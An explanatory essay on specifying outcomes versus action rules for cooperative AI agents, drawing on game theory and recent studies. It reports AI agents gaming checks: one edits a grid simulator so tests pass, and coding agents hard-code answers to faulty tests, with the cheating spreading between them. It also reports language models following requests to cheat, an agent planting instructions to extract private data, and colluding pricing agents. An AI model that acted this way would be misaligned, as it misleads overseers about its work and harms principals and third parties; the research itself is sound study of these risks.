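# Deploying cooperative AI agents in open-ended settings where good courses of action are not yet known

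## What is asked of an AI agent when nobody yet knows the good moves?

An AI agent is a software system that takes a general instruction, works out a plan and carries it out with little supervision. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Their plans often require them to deal with other parties. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent has to find suppliers, set prices and negotiate deals, and some of the parties it deals with will also be agents.

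The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its *principal*. Whoever sets the agent's aims or rules before deployment is its *designer*. The two coincide when a firm builds a purchasing agent for its own use. They come apart when a shopper sends out an agent whose aims a software company has largely settled. (Economists do not always separate them: Hadfield and Koh, who compare designing an agent to writing a contract, put the designer in the principal's place.)

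Agents already do business with one another. Companies use them to negotiate supplier contracts and are still deciding how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Large numbers of agents also work inside single organisations. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, interactive agents were working six hours for every employee hour by August 2026, as Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Even a non-technical employee there would need half the working week to read everything their own agents produce. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight, so a designer cannot rely on a person to correct each move an agent makes.

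Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long office experiment in December 2025 in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and spent under ten minutes telling Claude what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, with no fixed protocol and no human intervention. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. The participants were colleagues who had chosen to take part in a friendly market, and companies that trade for profit would give their agents quite different incentives.

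### Outcomes and expected utility

An *action* is a single move, such as naming a price. A *course of action* is a pattern of behavior over time, such as asking a high price, lowering it slowly, and telling the buyer about the faulty latch. An *outcome* is the situation that results from what all the agents do, so no agent determines it alone.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should prefer. A ranking alone would not be enough, because most choices have uncertain outcomes and the agent has to weigh how much better one outcome is than another. The *expected utility* of a choice is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

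Project Deal offers a convenient case. Anthropic ran four versions of the market side by side, and the same broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $38 in one version and $65 in another, where a stronger model represented the seller. Suppose now that a seller's agent holds a firm offer of $38, and estimates that holding out would bring $65 with probability 0.6 and no sale otherwise. If utility is simply dollars received, the sums are:

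- Accept: 1 × 38 = 38
- Hold out: 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 0 = 39

The agent should hold out, though the margin is small. But if the seller is about to move house and would count an unsold bicycle as a loss of 10, the second line becomes 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × (−10) = 35, and the agent should take the $38.

An outcome's *material payoff* is what it is worth to the principal. The agent's utility may equal that payoff, as in the first calculation, but a designer could also build an agent that gives some weight to what the buyer gets. Conitzer (2019) observes in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that economics and AI research have mostly taken an agent's preferences as given, whereas people who deploy AI systems have to choose them.

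Designers choose a language model's aims only indirectly, through training and written instructions, and Hadfield and Koh warn that nobody can be sure what the resulting agent is optimising. Some experiments have found that language models choose as if they maximised expected utility, but other researchers dispute that the models' preferences are stable or that designers can reliably steer them. A utility function therefore describes exactly what a designer wants from an agent, but at best approximates how the resulting agent behaves.

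### Open-ended settings

Nobody knows perfect play in chess, but the rules define every legal move, the number of players and who wins, so a program can find good moves by playing millions of games against itself. Poker adds hidden cards and chance, but its rules also define the moves and the aim. Conitzer points out that the definition of such a game makes clear who the agents are and what they want. Outside games, an aim that looks natural can produce bad results. In one of his examples, a social media service selects posts for the positive feedback they attract and ends up making society more polarised.

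A setting is *open-ended* when nobody can list the possible situations in advance, the other agents are unknown and keep changing, and an agent can only learn how good its choices are by trying them.

Project Deal was meant as a market in second-hand goods. One employee's agent used it to offer a free day with her dog, and after a surprisingly long discussion another agent accepted on behalf of a colleague, who then spent the day with the dog. A different employee had told her agent that it could buy itself a present for under five dollars, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. These surprises were harmless, but a designer who had tried to list the good moves beforehand would have listed neither. The difficulty grows with the stakes. Conitzer notes that a self-driving car can meet so many combinations of circumstances that nobody could ask people to rank the alternatives in each.

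Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, sending a well-defined request and getting back a well-defined result. They have trouble when the other agent is a long-lived peer with its own goals and neither ranks above the other. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) describes one of the company's experiments, in which several agents on one computer system were told to rewrite the same piece of server software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose and had begun fighting.

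Some counterparts are hostile. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as job contracts and leases. In one negotiation, an agent planted instructions in its messages to make the other side reveal private information, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the same article, Anthropic is looking for a degree of wariness that protects the user without making the agent constantly suspicious.

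Payoffs are the remaining unknown. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel to Project Deal, agents traded books for employees in six offices. Each agent had only a five-minute chat from which to learn its principal's tastes. Its ranking of ten books then agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals. Project Deal provides a clearer example, in which an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

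Taking an action does not always reveal how well it worked. In Project Deal, people represented by a weaker model sold for less and paid more without noticing. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of the weaker model's deals at 4.06 and the stronger model's at 4.05. An agent that learned only from its principal's satisfaction would also have missed the loss.

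### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a *game* is a situation in which each player's payoff depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. A description of a game needs only the players, the strategies available to each, and the payoffs from every combination of strategies.

Take two delivery firms in the same city, each with an agent that plans its routes. Each agent has gathered records that would help the other firm, such as which streets flood and which depots keep drivers waiting. It can share these data or withhold them. Sharing helps the other firm and costs its own firm part of its lead. The material payoffs are as follows, with the first firm's payoff before the comma:

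| | Second agent shares | Second agent withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First agent withholds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to testify against each other. Sharing is called *cooperating*, and withholding is called *defecting*.

Suppose each agent's utility is only its own firm's payoff. If the other agent shares, an agent gets 4 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If the other agent withholds, it gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. Withholding is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it does better than any alternative whatever the others do. If the other agent shares with probability *p*, the expected utility of sharing is 3*p*, while that of withholding is 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Withholding is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so a better forecast of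 the other agent's choice would not change the decision.

When both agents withhold, neither can gain by switching alone, since its firm's payoff would drop from 1 to 0. A set of strategies with this property, one for each player, is a *Nash equilibrium*. Mutual sharing is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could raise its own firm's payoff from 3 to 4 by withholding. Yet both firms would be better off with the 3 they get from mutual sharing than with the 1 they end up with. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. Conitzer gives a version with two self-driving cars that meet on the road. Driving aggressively is the dominant strategy for each, though both would do better if both drove defensively.

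The table is simpler than any open-ended setting in that whoever drew it had already decided what counts as sharing. In practice, the two agents would have to settle which records to send, how fresh they must be, whether to strip out customers' addresses, and what each firm may do with the data afterwards. An agent might send a complete file that is three months old. No one has written down whether that counts as cooperation, and a rule that covered this case would not cover the next one.

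What an agent must do to cooperate depends on the situation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from driving. A car would make room for another to cross several lanes if the other cooperated by moving along promptly instead of settling in front of it. A driver waiting for a parking space would gladly let the cars behind go past if they cooperated by leaving the space alone. 凤凰网 reports that some agents in the book market cooperated by knowingly accepting books their principals had ranked lower, so that every agent could bring one home, while agents ordered to bargain ruthlessly did slightly better for their own side. "Cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma thus stands for a course of action that the agents may still have to discover, and the 3 is each firm's payoff if both find it and keep to it.

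### Whom the agents serve

In the delivery example, each agent has one principal, and the principals are rivals. If both agents worked for a single company, that company would care only about the total, which is 6 when both share, 4 when one does and 2 when neither does. Agents that aimed at the total would both share, so there would be no dilemma. They could still fail to cooperate, for instance if each converted its records to the other's format and neither could then read what it received. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a failure to cooperate "miscoordination" when the agents have the same goal and "conflict" when their goals differ.

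An agent may also have several principals, like the "multiplayer agents" in Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, which work with many people at once in a shared workspace. Such an agent cannot rank outcomes until somebody has settled how much each person's wishes count. Conitzer treats this as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to merge many people's preferences into one. Since nobody can rank every possible outcome, he suggests asking people for relative judgements and combining those. One person might judge that saving 100 patients of one type is as valuable as saving 103 of another. An agent that remembers its users could also use what it learns from one against that user's interests when it serves the next. Conitzer remarks that if the designer wipes the memory between users, it may make more sense to speak of several agents.

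Cooperation can harm people who take no part in it. As Dafoe and colleagues use the word, cooperation improves the joint welfare of the participants, but they warn that skill at it can be used to exclude others and is closely related to skill at coercion. Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" for cooperation that is unwelcome, especially in markets, where sellers' pricing agents may learn to keep prices high together. The two delivery firms could also collude. If the records their agents exchanged were price lists, each firm might still collect its 3, but at the expense of customers, whose losses the table doesn't include.

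## Why specify the outcomes an agent should value instead of the actions it should take?

The designer of an agent for one of the delivery firms can instruct it in two ways. One is to write an *action rule*, which requires, permits or forbids kinds of action whatever the outcome, such as "send the flood records every Monday" or "never send customers' addresses". The other is to give the agent a utility function, which scores outcomes, and let the agent work out what to send. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) separates the "What?" of a task from the "How?" in the same way, and proposes that people teach an agent what to achieve and let it learn how through training.

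For open-ended settings, the case for specifying outcomes runs as follows:

1. Designers cannot list the good actions in advance.
2. Designers can rank outcomes more reliably than they can rank actions.
3. A capable agent can find actions that lead to highly ranked outcomes.
4. Therefore designers should specify which outcomes are good and leave the choice of actions to the agent.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and they are not equally secure.

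### Listing the good actions

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that a strategy for a repeated game specifies what a player would do after every history of play. Suppose two agents meet for five rounds, each has ten actions to choose from, and each sees what the other did. Every round then has 10 × 10 = 100 possible results. There is one history before the first round (nothing has happened yet), 100 before the second, 10,000 before the third, and so on. The number of histories for which a full plan needs an action is

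1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ + 100⁴ = 101,010,101.

A designer who trusts the agent to always follow the plan can leave out the histories in which it deviates. Only the other agent's moves then vary, which leaves 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 histories. That is still many histories to plan for in a five-round game, and an agent that writes free text has far more than ten possible actions in each round.

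The count is a weaker argument than it seems, though, because a short rule can cover every history. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of "grim trigger", a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player cooperates until someone defects and defects in every round after that. Scoring outcomes one at a time would take even more writing than listing actions, because five rounds can end in 100⁵, or ten billion, complete histories. A designer can't list either actions or outcomes individually, so the relevant comparison is between short rules and short utility functions.

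The grim trigger rule can be stated briefly because someone has already sorted the actions into cooperating and defecting. Outside a payoff table, sorting the actions is most of the work of writing such a rule. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) imagines a chief executive who tells a company's AI to maximise profits without harming anyone. The executive then has to decide whether driving a hard bargain, selling people things they don't need, or lobbying the government counts as harm. To settle these questions in detail, the executive would have to understand the AI's model of society, which is far too large for any person to grasp.

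A short rule also works poorly when the best action depends on what the other agent does. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who chooses the stag alone gets nothing, while one who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does.

| | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
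| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability *p*, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 4*p*, and hunting hare has a payoff of 3. Stag is better only if *p* is above 3/4. Its expected payoff is 3.6 with a partner who joins nine times out of ten, but only 2 with one who joins half the time. A better forecast of the other agent's choice can therefore change which option is better here, although it made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

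An agent that always hunts stag therefore does badly with an unreliable partner, and one that always hunts hare misses a larger payoff with a reliable partner. An agent that maximises its own payoff can keep the same utility function with either partner, because it chooses what to hunt based on its forecast of what the partner will do. A designer could instead write a conditional rule, "hunt stag if the other will join with probability above 3/4", but that threshold is right only for the current payoffs. The threshold equals the value of the hare divided by the value of a share in the stag, so it falls to 1/2 if the hare is worth only 2. A designer who writes a rule general enough to cover every such case has told the agent to compare expected payoffs, and so has given it a utility function.

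### Ranking the outcomes

Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They support this with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. Whether such problems really are harder to solve than to check is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Few real outcomes can be checked so precisely. They also give the more ordinary example of peer review, since assessing a research paper is often much easier than writing a good one.

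Leike and colleagues also describe cases where outcomes are hard to judge. A yes-or-no answer may be as hard to check as to produce, though asking for an explanation helps. People also struggle to judge outcomes that are very technical, such as machine code, or that take a long time to unfold, such as the effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. For these cases, they propose that agents trained on simpler tasks help people judge the outcomes. For example, someone who wants an agent to write a novel could have an assistant agent summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one generation of agents to the next.

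The office market at Anthropic gives mixed evidence. Anyone selling a broken bicycle would prefer $65 to $38. But participants saw only the deals their own agents made, and those who got worse prices considered their deals about as fair as the other participants considered theirs.

Expected utility also requires numbers, and in 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved when suitable numbers exist. Hibbard sets out their four conditions, which concern preferences among *lotteries*, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each:

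- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the principal prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if M is at least as good as L, and L is at least as good as K, then M is at least as good as K.
- *Continuity*: if L lies between K and M, some mixture of K and M is exactly as good as L.
- *Independence*: if M is better than L, it stays better when the principal mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportions.

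If and only if the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the principal does.

Continuity also suggests a way to measure utilities. We can give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, then ask the principal what probability of getting the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, would be as good as a given outcome in between. That probability is the middle outcome's utility. A seller who cares only about dollars would give up a sure $38 for a chance of $65 if the probability were above 38/65, or about 0.58. The seller who was about to move house, and who counted an unsold bicycle as a loss of 10, would want a probability above 48/75, or 0.64. The agent estimated the probability at 0.6, so it should have held out for $65 for the first seller and accepted $38 for the second.

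This method takes one question per outcome, and there are too many outcomes to ask about, as Conitzer pointed out for self-driving cars. For example, a program that matches kidney donors with patients searches through exponentially many alternatives. Even a model that learns to predict people's rankings has to represent them more compactly than by listing every outcome in order. The natural first step is to assume that the objective is *linear*, meaning that the value of saving two patients is the sum of the values of saving each. If a program could save any combination of 30 patients, there would be more than a billion possible outcomes, but a linear objective would need only 30 numbers.

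A linear valuation ignores how one thing can change the value of another. An agent that valued snowboards at $80 apiece would pay $80 for a second, identical one, which is roughly the mistake one agent made in the office market. Conitzer treats linearity as a starting point and hopes later work can drop it.

The numbers must also be consistent with each other. Suppose a manager at a delivery firm judges one lost parcel to be as bad as 20 late ones, and one late parcel to be as bad as 3 extra kilometres of driving. A lost parcel must then be as bad as 60 extra kilometres. If the manager judges it to be as bad as only 40, no set of weights can satisfy all three judgements.

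Combining several people's judgements brings a further difficulty. If one manager equates a lost parcel with 20 late ones and another with 30, the average is 25. But a designer who asked what fraction of a lost parcel a late one represents would hear 1/20 and 1/30, which average to 1/24. The agent's aims would depend on which way round the designer had put the question. (Multiplying the two figures and taking the square root gives the same answer both ways, a lost parcel being as bad as about 24.5 late ones.)

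An agent that assigns values and probabilities to outcomes can reach a decision where a rule about actions contradicts itself. Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Hibbard imagines a robot police officer facing a hitman who is aiming at a victim. Shooting the hitman breaks the first half of the law, and holding fire probably breaks the second. Each man may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, so there are nine possible outcomes. Hibbard scores them from 0 to 1, with the victim's fate counting four times as much as the hitman's, and estimates the probability of each. Shooting then has an expected value of 0.764 and holding fire 0.36, so the robot shoots.

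The robot's decision depends heavily on the weights. If the two men counted equally, the same probabilities would give about 0.55 for shooting and 0.6 for holding fire, and the robot would hold fire. The designer no longer has to say when a robot may shoot, but must say how much a hitman's life is worth compared with his victim's, which people may find just as hard. The premise about ranking outcomes is therefore plausible for prices and parcels, but much less certain when people disagree morally about the outcomes themselves.

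### Leaving the search to the agent

Hibbard's equations show how an ideal agent would get from a utility function to an action. Write *h* for the history so far, *ha* for that history followed by the action *a*, and *hao* for the same followed by the observation *o*, which is whatever the agent sees in response. Then

*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ × the highest *v*(*ha*) among the available actions

*v*(*ha*) = the sum, over every possible *o*, of ρ(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*)

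Here *u* is the utility function, ρ is the agent's estimate of how likely each response is, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent applies the two equations in turn, looking further ahead each time, and picks the action with the highest value. The designer supplies *u* and γ, while the agent learns ρ from experience, including how other agents tend to respond.

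Running this search in full for the five-round game would mean comparing ten billion histories, so real agents have to take shortcuts. They can still find actions that no designer would have thought of. Leike and colleagues cite the 37th move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, made in a famous match. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in the program's favour. AlphaGo had first learned from records of human games, but its designers did not need to know that move to recognise a win.

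In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) start by assuming that those who delegate trust their agents' ability. In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil, and each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do. A parliament could order its commission to send in the army. It could instead tell the commission to make whatever demands it thinks best for the country, perhaps rewarding it in proportion to the utility of the final outcome. The parliaments may not know what such an open instruction will lead to, but they may still prefer it because they trust the commissions' judgement more than their own.

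Trusting agents to choose their own actions has limits, even when the outcomes they should value are specified well. An agent can be good at finding actions that benefit its own side and still fail to reach an agreement with another agent. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two agents who both demand a desert with military force end up in a devastating war, and they accept that even highly skilled strategists may fail to settle on the same peaceful equilibrium. Their remedy, the safe Pareto improvement, changes the agents' instructions so that every principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents play.

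An agent with exactly the right reward function may also behave wrongly, for instance because it explored too little to discover anything better. Leike and colleagues call this problem the "reward-result gap". Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes a simulation in which agents learned how much of their income to save. Those that had learned to save well while poor saved badly once they were rich, and vice versa. Learning is harder still when agents keep adjusting to one another, because each agent's environment keeps changing and methods built for a single learner rely on a stable one.

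Naudé's deeper worry draws on the statistician Leonard Savage, who thought that expected utility suits "small worlds", where one can always consider the possible consequences before acting. In a "large world", some consequences cannot be anticipated. Naudé concluded in 2023 that expected utility theory confines AI to narrow applications, such as chatbots and search engines. Agents have since moved beyond those applications and now haggle with strangers, but Savage's distinction still matters. When one agent in the office market offered a free day with a dog, the agent that accepted had no probability for such an offer and no instruction about what it was worth. It had to guess how its principal would value an outcome that nobody had described, and better search would not have helped. In open-ended settings, an agent therefore needs to extend its principal's ranking of outcomes to new cases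 as well as pursue it.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, apply the argument to language-model agents that interact with one another. Developers usually align a language model by training it on people's judgements of its outputs. Lu and colleagues object that this practice developed around assistants that talk to a single user. Someone who rates an answer as helpful or harmless may not consider the payoffs, or the expectations about other agents, that determine how a negotiation ends. Lu and colleagues therefore treat alignment among many agents as a problem of designing objectives, in which the designer chooses a utility function from economics and builds it into the agent before deployment.

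Lu and colleagues want the resulting agent's choices to fit the chosen preferences, change appropriately when the payoffs change, and stay stable across prompts and subject areas. An agent that keeps hunting stag after its partner has become unreliable fails the second of these requirements. They report that unmodified language models often respond too little to incentives.

Their training method still partly depends on knowing the good actions. They worked out the best choices under each utility function in games small enough to solve, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of those choices and the reasoning behind them. In an open-ended setting, the method works only if the agent applies the underlying preference to situations that nobody has solved.

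### Utility functions over whole histories

So far, "outcome" has mostly meant how things stand at the end. Hibbard instead equates an outcome with the whole history of an agent's actions and observations, because that history is all the agent knows about the outcome. A utility function can then score each history by how many rules the agent broke and how serious those rules were. Hibbard concludes that utility functions can express rule-based ethics.

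The contrast between specifying outcomes and specifying actions may be empty, because any action rule can be written as a utility function. The function assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent obeyed the rule throughout and 0 to every other, so an agent that maximises it follows the rule. Leike and colleagues use a similar construction to argue that, if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward function would produce it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* presents an extreme version, the researcher Rohin Shah's counterargument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even that of a creature that just twitches.

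The objection is mathematically correct, since "maximise expected utility" does not by itself favour one action over another. But rewarding outcomes and rewarding actions require the designer to know very different things. A designer can reward a high price for a bicycle without knowing anything about selling bicycles, whereas rewarding obedience to a full plan for the five-round game requires already having the plan, with its thousands of entries.

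We can test whether a utility function specifies outcomes or actions by replacing the other agent and checking whether the best action can change. In the stag hunt, an agent whose utility function is based on payoffs should hunt stag with a reliable partner and hare with an unreliable one. If its utility function instead gives 1 for hunting stag and 0 for anything else, it should hunt stag with either partner. This second function is an action rule written as a utility function, so it has the same weakness as other action rules.

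The contrast between outcomes and actions is therefore one of degree and depends on how much of the history the utility function takes into account. Suppose two agents each sell the same bicycle for $38, and only one of them mentions the faulty latch. If an outcome consists only of who ends up with the bicycle and the money, the two sales are equally good. If it also includes what the buyer knew, a designer can give the honest sale a higher utility. Each added detail lets the utility function capture more of what people care about, but also makes it longer and more like a rulebook.

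At the other extreme, many learning systems use a *Markov reward*, which scores each step using only the current situation, the action and the situation that follows. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that for some sets of acceptable behaviour, no such reward exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction". Always going north and always going south are both ideal. An agent that goes north from one place and south from the next fails the task, but in each place it does what one of the ideal agents would do there. A Markov reward that gives both ideal agents the top score must therefore give it to this agent too.

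Whether today's delivery keeps a promise likewise depends on what the agent agreed to last week. A designer who wants the agent to value keeping promises must either let the utility depend on the past or include a record of past promises in the description of the current situation.

An agent that is penalized for an action will also still take it if the gain is large enough. Suppose a seller's agent is scored on the dollars it earns, minus 30 if it hides a faulty latch. It could get $65 by hiding the latch and $38 by mentioning it. Hiding it would score only 35, so the agent mentions it. But if a careless buyer offers $75, hiding it scores 45, and the agent keeps quiet. To rule out concealment, the deduction must exceed anything the agent could ever gain by it, and in an open-ended setting the designer does not know how much that is.

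## When do rules about actions work better?

A designer who forbids concealment, instead of deducting points for it, does not have to guess how much the agent could gain by it. The agent must mention the faulty latch whatever the buyer offers. Rules about actions have this advantage whenever a utility function leaves something out or gives it the wrong weight, and the main argument for rules is that nearly every utility function written by people has one of these flaws.

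### Optimising a flawed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn this argument into a mathematical model. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes and *deontological* if it scores actions directly. Their model has four steps:

1. The designer has a true reward function, which gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1 but is too complex to write down.
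2. The designer therefore gives the agent a *proxy*, an approximate reward function built from code, written principles or people's choices between examples.
3. The agent learns how likely each outcome is under each of its possible plans.
4. It carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy reward, and the designer receives the true reward of whatever happens.

The designer settles the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and never revises it.

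Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The higher baseline is the result of a plan chosen in complete ignorance of both the environment and the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the result of a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary reward function, which would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A *catastrophe* is a result below some chosen threshold between the two baselines, so it leaves the designer worse off than the useless robot would.

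Marklund and colleagues' main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. An incompetent agent would be much safer, since it would struggle to get any change accepted. The operator could penalise this trick once someone noticed it, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

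Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe. In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). Let *q* be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, *p* the probability that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and *V* the threshold for catastrophe. The proxy must then contain at least

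(1/*p*) × [*V* log(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))]

bits of information, with logarithms to base 2. The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because the designer has to say more to single one out. That outcome may then turn out to be unattainable, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/*p* safe outcomes for the agent to fall back on.

Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, the agent could bring about one in a million, and the threshold is 1/2. The bracket comes to about 4, so the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. The formula counts only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome from the rest, which is much less than a full description unless safe outcomes are extremely rare. Marklund and colleagues expect vastly larger numbers for a coding agent, but they count full descriptions.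 They reckon that it might take terabytes to specify one outcome, with all its future prompts, data and logs, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no clue to the value of any other. Real preferences are more structured, since anyone who would rather sell a bicycle for $65 than $38 would also rather sell it for $64 than $38. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same value, but the values of different clusters are unrelated. They argue that the designer's task remains just as large, but they assume that an agent can attain either every outcome in a cluster or none of them, whereas an agent that cannot get exactly $65 for the bicycle may still get $64.

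The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to what is attainable and that the agent maximises the proxy perfectly. It is therefore best read as a warning about extremely capable agents with permanently fixed objectives. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training a system before they deploy it, and that once training stops, the system no longer explicitly optimises such an objective. They leave open whether it might still behave as if it did.

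They also prove a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, even very little information is enough for some proxy to do better than the ignorant baseline, provided the designer limits how hard the agent optimises it. Developers already do this by stopping training early or by keeping a model close to an earlier version of itself. But an agent limited this way will also find fewer of the good actions that the designer could not have listed.

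### What people ask for when they only have to set a goal

Some principals set flawed objectives deliberately, because setting a goal can let them profit from conduct they would hesitate to order. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this by showing people in the United States ten die rolls and paying them one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so reporting honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others delegated the task to a simple program.

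| Who reported, and on what instructions | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant, without a program | about 95% |
| A program, following a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program, trained on one of three sets of examples | about 50% |
| A program, with a dial set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second study had 801 and let them choose whether to delegate. Half chose to delegate, and their results were very similar to those of the first study.

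The dial had seven settings, one of which would have made the program report every roll correctly. Köbis and colleagues counted the other six as at least partial cheating, so the 85% who chose them did not all demand maximum profit. Participants who set a goal could choose honesty, but they never had to write anything as blunt as "when the die shows 1, report 6". Even participants who had to write explicit rules cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

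In a third study, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, as the employees in Anthropic's office market did. Only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, about the same share as with explicit rules. The larger difference was between human agents and language models. In the die-roll task and a similar task about reporting income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. Four language models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

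Köbis and colleagues then added reminders to the models' instructions. One stated that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity, another that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and a third that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still complied with most requests to cheat unless the outright prohibition came at the end of the principal's message. At least for these models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are now old, a rule that named the forbidden action worked better than an appeal to values. But writing that rule required knowing about the die rolls, and Köbis and colleagues consider such task-specific prohibitions hard to use on a large scale.

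### Cheating spreads between agents

Newer agents cheat too, even when their principals have told them not to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. *Reward hacking* means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in how someone measures the work. Here an agent could do it by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected. Every agent's instructions forbade this and told it to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

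When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the instructions, where the teams had been told that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence added, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, and with it removed, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. Telling agents about this proxy was enough to make many of them pursue it at the expense of working code.

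When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and nothing was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three further rounds from 30% to 12%. Warnings were much less effective once the system had approved a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, but only 20% if it was unlabelled.

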